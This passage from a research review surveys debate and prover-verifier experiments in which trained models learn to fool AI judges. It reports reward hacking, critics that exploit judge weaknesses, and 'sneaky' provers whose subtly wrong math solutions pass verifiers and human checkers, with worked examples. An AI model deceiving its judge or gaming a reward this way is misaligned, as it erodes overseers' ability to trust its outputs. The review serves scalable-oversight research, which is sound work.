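The proposer kept improving while its judge got worse, probably because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Even if a judge rejects 80% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers. A proposer that exploits the judge does more damage, because wrong answers may then earn as much as correct ones. Elasky and colleagues make a similar point about rewards in general, that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting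 a right one only withholds a reward.

If the critic wins nearly every debate, correct and wrong answers both receive almost no reward, so the proposer has little to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the starting points differed. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already grade most of the solutions. They think this is why the other group made the task harder by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words. Kenton and colleagues' own model had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and adjusted all of the debaters' weights.

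Critique length may matter as much. In the other experiment the critic could write several hundred words, while Google DeepMind's critic had at most 150. Both critics earned reward for getting solutions rejected, and Google DeepMind's became more emphatic when it had more room. The Qwen results come from a single random seed, so the exact course of that run could be partly due to chance. Still, both experiments indicate that a critic will exploit the judge if it can, though their results differ on how much this harms the proposer.

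### Why exploits carry over to new problems

Kenton and colleagues found that exploits carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. They repeated their experiment with a fifth of the training problems. When they rewarded the model for correct answers, its reward on the training problems rose faster, but it did noticeably worse on new ones, which suggests that it had learned things specific to the problems it had seen. When the reward came only from the judge, the gap in performance between training problems and new ones widened only slightly.

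They attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every question, whereas solving a geometry problem may teach a model little about number theory. They warn that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to exploit the judge on every problem.

The same regularity might help a judge that could learn. A tactic that appears in nearly every answer gives the judge many examples of it, and recognising it once could protect the judge on every topic. A tactic that suited only one kind of problem would be less useful to the debater but harder for the judge to learn about.

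Another of the DeepMind tests suggests that exploits also have an advantage over honest persuasion. The researchers kept a proposer's solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right. It learned this reasonably well, so the model could tell good solutions from bad ones. In the other version, the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and progress was slow.

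The critic could thus recognise the truth but struggled to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial judgement, but they did not establish which. If the second explanation is the main one, improving the critic would do little for accuracy unless developers also improved the judge.

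### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of a debate produced the result. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead used best-of-n selection, which is cheaper. A model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. Increasing n selects more strongly for answers the judge rates highly, without changing the model.

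For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 texts. A smaller open model then estimated the chance that each solution was correct. The researchers could separately choose how strongly to select solutions, critiques and rebuttals, which is difficult when all the debaters learn together. The 28 questions covered programming problems, visual puzzles with coloured grids, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof.

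Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even as the judge became more confident in the chosen solutions. With a critic, this no longer happened, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on both programming and puzzles.

In Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the solution. Giving the proposer more room to think before answering helped more than debate in Lean, but less than debate on programming and puzzles.

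Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference to the average result in any of the three areas, but Arcadia Alignment found that the effect varied widely between questions. On one programming problem, a critique containing a failed search for a counterexample left the judge 59% confident in a wrong program. Another critique included a worked case where the program gave the wrong result, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Stronger selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, where some critiques contained such cases. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained none, and selecting the most persuasive critique made the result worse.

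A follow-up suggests that the number of critiques may matter more than their strength. Averaging the judge's confidence over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy substantially. Picking out the most damaging of these critiques added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging probably helps because any single critique may mislead the judge or miss the point.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that training with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. One likely reason for the difference is that picking the best of ten or twenty solutions may not apply enough pressure to find a particular critic's weaknesses, whereas a proposer in training can keep searching until it finds them. Arcadia Alignment raises this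 possibility and says its results don't settle whether stronger critics help.

Best-of-n selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a tactic that a model learns on some questions and then uses on all of them. A tactic of this kind became dominant in Google DeepMind's experiment. Selection is useful for comparing debate formats, but it probably underestimates how far trained debaters can exploit a judge.

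### When an untrained critic helps

An earlier question is whether the judge can make use of a critic before any optimisation begins. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. They compared debate with a single adviser who had written the answer and argued for it. Their measure averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the answer for itself:

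| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, single adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. These were the only pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the only pairs in which the judge still checked about as often after a critic had spoken. There are too few pairs to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other, or from the effect of the models' general ability.

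Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge noticeably more likely to reject right ones. On programming problems, a second adviser working independently did not have the same effect, which suggests that the criticism itself helped, not just the extra text.

These critics had not been trained to win and were free to agree with the proposer. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, so the judge could learn something just from whether the critic agreed. Training can remove that information. By the end of Google DeepMind's runs, the critic almost always attacked, so the judge could learn very little from the disagreement itself, and only the content of the attack could help.

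Adding another debater doesn't guarantee useful criticism. Elasky and colleagues first tried a format in which two proposers each offered an answer. They dropped it because the judge scored each answer separately, so neither proposer had a reason to engage with the other's answer.

### How quickly a fixed judge fails

Kenton and colleagues report timing as percentages of a training run, so their results don't show how many steps a model needs to defeat a judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this directly, but without debate. Wang trained two small Qwen models to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The 42 runs covered eight judges and 12 combinations of model and judge. In each training step, the model wrote 64 answers.

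Wang set each judge's standard so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two models. The halfway point is when that share had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at start | Steps to halfway point | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
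|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 19 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 19 | 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 25 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 26 | 86% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 45% | 39 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28% | 44 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | about 190 | 47% |

The weakest judges reached the halfway point after the model had written only about 1,200 answers. The figure for the strongest judge is an estimate, because three of its four runs ended before reaching that point. Even so, that judge was accepting almost half of all wrong answers by the end.

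The models gained very little mathematical skill. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, and under the weakest judge it fell from 33% to 2%. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had found the same pattern when a model judged its own answers. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points, so the judge was at least part of the reason that model had learned so little. The smaller model gained too little from true answers for Wang to be sure it had improved at all.

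The successful wrong answers mostly looked like ordinary solutions. The strongest judge accepted one in which every step was right except the final addition, which gave 31 instead of 41. A judge might find it harder to learn to catch this kind of error than the conspicuous tactic that spread in Google DeepMind's experiment, because it would have to check the arithmetic each time.

Some exploits depended on the judge. Wang took wrong answers from the runs with Qwen2.5 judges and showed them to Llama-3.2 3B. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B judge had little effect on the Llama model, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges partly worked. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by contrast, found that errors carried over between families of judges. Replacing a judge with a different model may therefore remove some exploits, but developers can't rely on this.

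### What sets the pace

The gap in ability between the model and its judge may explain the speed of judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues say that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises, and their weakened judge did fail faster. But weakening a judge makes it worse in absolute terms as well as relative to the model, so either change could explain the faster failure.

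Wang tried to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from the effect of its lead over the model. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of the model reached the halfway point after 26 steps, while a judge about five times the size of a larger model took 90. If the gap determined the pace, the first judge should have taken at least as long as the second. Another comparison pointed the same way. These results suggest that the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the model.

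The experiment gives better evidence about how far judges eventually failed than about how quickly they failed. Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. The data could not separate the effect of the judge's quality on the speed of failure from the effect of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it could solve about as many problems, so the experiment hardly tested judges weaker than the models they supervise, the case that most concerns people who work on debate.

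Within each family of models, the larger judge resisted the debaters better, but size alone is not a reliable guide to a judge's quality. Of the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, one ended up accepting 47% of wrong answers and another 89%. Wang also tried to use measurements made before training to predict how badly three new judges would fail. The chosen measure was no better a predictor than the judge's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, though three judges were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

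These speeds all describe how fast a model exploits a judge that cannot learn. They can help a developer who plans to retrain the judge estimate how soon the first correction would have to come. Against the weakest judges in Wang's experiment, a correction after 50 steps would have come well after the halfway point, while the strongest judges would have left more time. Experiments in which the judge also learns are needed to show how the debaters would respond to the corrected judge and whether they would take longer to exploit it.

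## Experiments in which the judge is trained too

Retraining a judge requires knowing which of its verdicts were wrong. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key for their mathematics problems but used it to train a critic, not the judge. Other researchers have trained the judge, in some cases while the models it judged were also learning. Most of them relied on known answers, and several replaced debate with a simpler contest that has no critic.

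### Debate judges that learn from known answers

Anthropic trained a judge and debaters together in 2023. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes debates between versions of Claude 2 in the hidden-story format that Michael and colleagues used with people, except that each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The more strongly the judge favoured a debater's answer, the more reward that debater earned. After a random share of the debates, the training procedure also adjusted the judge towards the correct answer, which came from the reading test's answer key. Accuracy on 500 new questions changed as follows:

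| Training steps | Judge that read the arguments | Judge that saw only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The first judge seems to have become better at weighing arguments. The second judge trained on the same questions and did not improve, so the first can't have gained just by learning which answers sound plausible. More informative debaters don't explain the gain either, because Radhakrishnan averaged each judge's accuracy over debaters from all stages of training.

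It is less clear whether the judge became harder to fool. Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones, but their strength had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge made many more mistakes when one debater was stronger than the other, though this affected the judge from step 50 less than earlier judges. Radhakrishnan did not track individual tactics, and the debaters had little time in 50 steps to replace any that stopped working.

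The update also proposes a more demanding test in which developers would train a judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train new debaters against it on an unfamiliar task. This would show how much of its skill the judge keeps when both the subject and the arguments change. Anthropic did not yet have enough suitable tasks to try it.

A year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo to judge debates, using verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments. They did this partly because the original model agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time. They then kept the judge fixed while training much smaller Llama models to debate. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, but did not rise when the researchers trained a lone adviser to persuade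 it.

The advisers had apparently learned what worked on that particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues tested the models with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with only 0.51 for the advisers. Debaters also came to quote the story almost twice as much, while advisers quoted it less and repeated themselves. Training the judge beforehand had removed its known habit of agreeing, but it was the opposing debater that discouraged the models from finding other weaknesses.

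Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, with debates between copies of a larger model as additional input. The small model then labelled new data, and the larger model learned from those labels. This worked better than standard methods on a set of language tasks, and combining several small models helped them handle long arguments. But the larger model could not then adapt its arguments to the judge it had helped to train, so the experiment can't show how long the judge's new skill would last.

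### A practical test of prover-estimator debate

The theorem on prover-estimator debate guarantees good behaviour only if training brings both debaters close to an equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to get close to one with reinforcement learning. The proposer and critic both started as a Llama model with one billion parameters and debated questions about long passages of text. A much stronger model replaced the human judge, checking the last remaining claim several times and taking a majority vote.

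Guan and Hou kept this final judge fixed and instead trained the critic on labels, which were the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims. They updated the critic after every batch of debates but the proposer only once every five batches, in line with the theoretical recommendation that the critic learn faster.

Neither debater learned much. The critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving. The proposer's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of updates.

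In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the proposer's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic rated each of them at about 50%, although it had the passage in front of it. A proposer that knows a subclaim is true should easily beat such a critic by betting that 50% is too low. This proposer didn't, perhaps because it couldn't tell which subclaims were true or because its rewards were too erratic to learn from. Guan and Hou think the problems made each other worse, because incoherent subclaims produced unreliable labels, which weakened the critic and left the proposer with less to learn from.

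They conclude that training can't necessarily follow incentives that are good in theory, and that small models alone don't explain the failure. The second conclusion seems too strong, since the limitations they list include small models, scarce computing power and short debates. In their abstract, they also describe debaters that exploited the critic's weaknesses, but the proposer barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit very much.

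Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They recommend first training the critic alone on clean subclaims, and testing for obfuscation only once both debaters are learning reliably.

### Judges trained against deliberate deception

Researchers have had more success with the prover-verifier game, a simpler contest that has no critic. A proposer (the prover) tries to get its claim accepted whether or not it is true. The judge (the verifier) learns from correct answers to accept only true claims.

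*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) begins with toy problems. In one, the judge had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the image, so the proposer told it where to look. When there was no blue plus, the proposer learned to point at whatever looked most like one.

After training, Anil and colleagues froze the judge, trained the proposer much further, and also searched directly for messages that would fool the judge. The judge still accepted almost no false claims, while a judge trained alongside a fully cooperative proposer accepted all of them. The first judge had learned to look at the spot and see whether the plus is there, a check that no message can defeat. Where such a check exists, a judge can apparently learn it once and stay hard to fool.

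They also prove that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the proposer commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the judge would use any useful information to reject its false claims. If the judge commits first, the only stable outcome is one in which the judge checks claims reliably. Committing first can help the judge because the game isn't zero-sum; both players gain when the judge accepts a true claim.

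### Five rounds of retraining

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI later ran the game over several rounds with models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). In each round they trained the judge, then trained a proposer to play two roles. The proposer earned reward for convincing the judge, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The next judge learned from solutions by the original model and by the proposers of all earlier rounds.

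Both models went back to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the judge's training data changed. Each sneaky proposer therefore began with the same abilities, so the number of steps it needed to fool the judge measures how hard a successful tactic had become to find. This corresponds to c, the cost of a refresh, in the market model. Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of steps rose from round to round, and confirmed this by attacking the judges with separate proposers that played only the sneaky role.

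The results depended heavily on the size of the judge, measured by the computing power that went into its initial training:

| Judge's size relative to the proposer | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and the solutions were poor |
| 1/1,000 | Some attackers still succeeded until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker succeeded after round 0 |
| Equal | The judge did not become more robust |

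Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a proposer as large as its judge can predict the judge's mistakes too easily, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. Each attack ended after 8,000 steps, so longer attacks might have succeeded against more of the judges.

The market model holds the difficulty of fooling the judge constant. If retraining the judge keeps increasing that difficulty, new tactics should eventually stop being worthwhile. However, restarting the proposer every round removed an opposing effect. In debate training, the debaters normally continue from where they left off and may get better at finding tactics.

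The researchers also chose the proportions of old and new solutions in the judge's training data by checking whether the judge became more robust over the rounds. The experiment is good evidence that retraining can make a judge harder to fool, but weaker evidence that it usually will.

### Unfamiliar attackers and subtler errors

Two of the proposer types used in the attacks followed reward rules that were not in the judge's training. They also needed more steps to succeed against later judges, so the judge had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar opponents. Because these proposers came from the same family of models and worked on the same kind of problem, this was a fairly mild test of new tactics.

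The deceptions that still worked became harder to see. In an early example, a sneaky solution added 45 and 90 to get 110 and then converted three hours into 150 minutes. In a later one, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with each $50 gallon covering 400. The solution reads sensibly, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. Another late example was less subtle and gave November 11 days, but GPT-4 rated the average portion of a sneaky solution as sounder in later rounds.

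This could be a problem for a developer who relies on people to catch what the judge misses. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution spotted fewer of the sneaky errors in later rounds, though this was in a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. In the main study, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful proposer's solutions. In exchange for this clarity, the proposer solved fewer problems than one trained only to give correct answers.

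Retraining can also make the judge easier to fool. In one variation, Kirchner and colleagues gave the sneaky proposer a fixed penalty for any correct answer, however convincing. The number of steps a sneaky proposer needed to fool the judge fell between rounds 1 and 3, and began to rise again only from round 5.

The researchers think the two roles had drifted into different writing styles. A very small classifier could easily tell which role had written a solution, so the judge could do well in training by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. A sneaky proposer in the next round might then fool the judge simply by changing its style. In the more successful version, the styles grew more alike over the rounds until the classifier could do little better than guess. Anil and colleagues had the same worry, so they tested a frozen judge against a retrained proposer instead of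 relying on the judge's accuracy during training.

In another variation, closer to ordinary training, the proposer had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the judge. Later judges generally withstood this proposer for longer. But their robustness only sometimes carried over to attackers with other reward rules, and people did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions.

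### How retraining can reinforce a judge's bias

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) compared debate with several versions of the prover-verifier game. GPT-4o argued about whether a program was correct, and the smaller GPT-4o mini judged. The researchers had inserted a small bug into half the programs, so they knew the right verdicts. Over eight rounds, they retrained the arguing models and the judge from scratch on transcripts from all the earlier rounds.

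Every format made the judge somewhat more accurate than a judge trained alone. The gain was largest, at around 11%, when the judge could question one proposer or two allied proposers. The researchers also had the judge evaluate each program ten times and counted the ones it got wrong every time. Most formats reduced this number, which is encouraging because debaters can most reliably exploit errors that a judge makes consistently.

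In debate, the judge started out reluctant to accept programs, and retraining made it more reluctant. Hammond and Adam-Day retrained it only on transcripts in which its verdict was right. Suppose half of 100 programs are correct, and the judge accepts 20 of the 100, choosing no better than chance. It will correctly accept about 10 programs and correctly reject about 40. Four-fifths of its next training examples are then rejections, so it learns that rejecting is usually right.

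They fixed this by replacing the judge's verdict with the true one in a gradually shrinking share of the transcripts. The number of programs the judge always got wrong then fell in every format, and debate benefited particularly. A developer who didn't know the right answers couldn't make this correction, and would have trouble even choosing which transcripts to keep.

Hammond and Adam-Day compared the formats at the end of training and did not measure whether each new judge took longer to fool. They tested the judge only with the models it had trained alongside, so its resistance to unfamiliar tactics is also unknown.

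### Retraining a judge without known answers

Developers often score a chatbot's responses with a reward model, a judge trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct such a judge without collecting more human judgments. The researchers trained an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. When the two models disagreed sharply, the researchers assumed that the response was bad.

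They added about 1,000 of these responses to the original training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Chatbot training against the corrected models could run for three times as many steps as usual without reward hacking (exploiting errors in a score).

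A dedicated attacker may find weaknesses long before ordinary training does. In a controlled test, the attacker fooled the reward model on all 128 test prompts, while a model trained against the reward model for much longer than was useful fooled it on about 8%. Developers could use such attacks to correct a judge before the debaters discover its weaknesses, which in the market model means raising the learning speed.

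The method depends on the second model detecting faults that the first one misses. It worked well for glaring faults, such as missing punctuation or random text in the middle of a response. Greater disagreement between the models went with lower quality among the attacker's responses (a correlation of −0.70), but there was almost no such relationship among ordinary responses (−0.05). An obfuscated argument that both models rated as sound would cause no disagreement, so it would not enter the training data.

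Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when their own attack failed, but a different attack might still have succeeded. Their result is therefore better evidence about this attack than about exploits in general. The model that Liu, Mou and colleagues trained, for example, kept finding new loopholes after each repair.

### Whether old exploits return

A judge that learns to resist a new tactic may forget how to resist an old one, much as credit card holders forgot about late fees. The obvious test is to save the misleading arguments from each round and show them to every later judge. None of these studies appears to have reported such a test.

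Kirchner and colleagues' experiment provides some indirect evidence about whether old tricks start working again. Their sneaky proposer started each round from the same weights, so if an easy early trick had started working again, the proposer would probably have found it about as quickly as it did the first time. In the successful version, the number of steps rose, which suggests that this didn't happen. In the version where the number fell for a while, old tricks may have come back, or the judge may have relied on style in a way that left it open to new tricks.

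Kirchner and colleagues, Hammond and Adam-Day, and Bukharin and colleagues also guarded against forgetting by training each new judge from scratch on both old and new examples. We can therefore learn little from their results about a judge that just keeps learning from the latest debates, which would take less compute.

Anthropic's judge did learn that way. Its average accuracy rose on a test that included debaters from early in training, so it can't have forgotten much. However, 50 steps gave it little time to forget.

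Keeping old examples gets harder as they accumulate. Kirchner and colleagues gave every judge the same number of solutions per problem and divided the share from earlier proposers equally among the rounds. That works for five rounds. After a hundred, at most 1% of the examples would show any one round's tactics, and a developer would have to train on more data or choose which old tactics to show the judge less often.

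No experiment here compared frequent with infrequent retraining while keeping everything else the same, so the market model's predictions about update speed remain untested.
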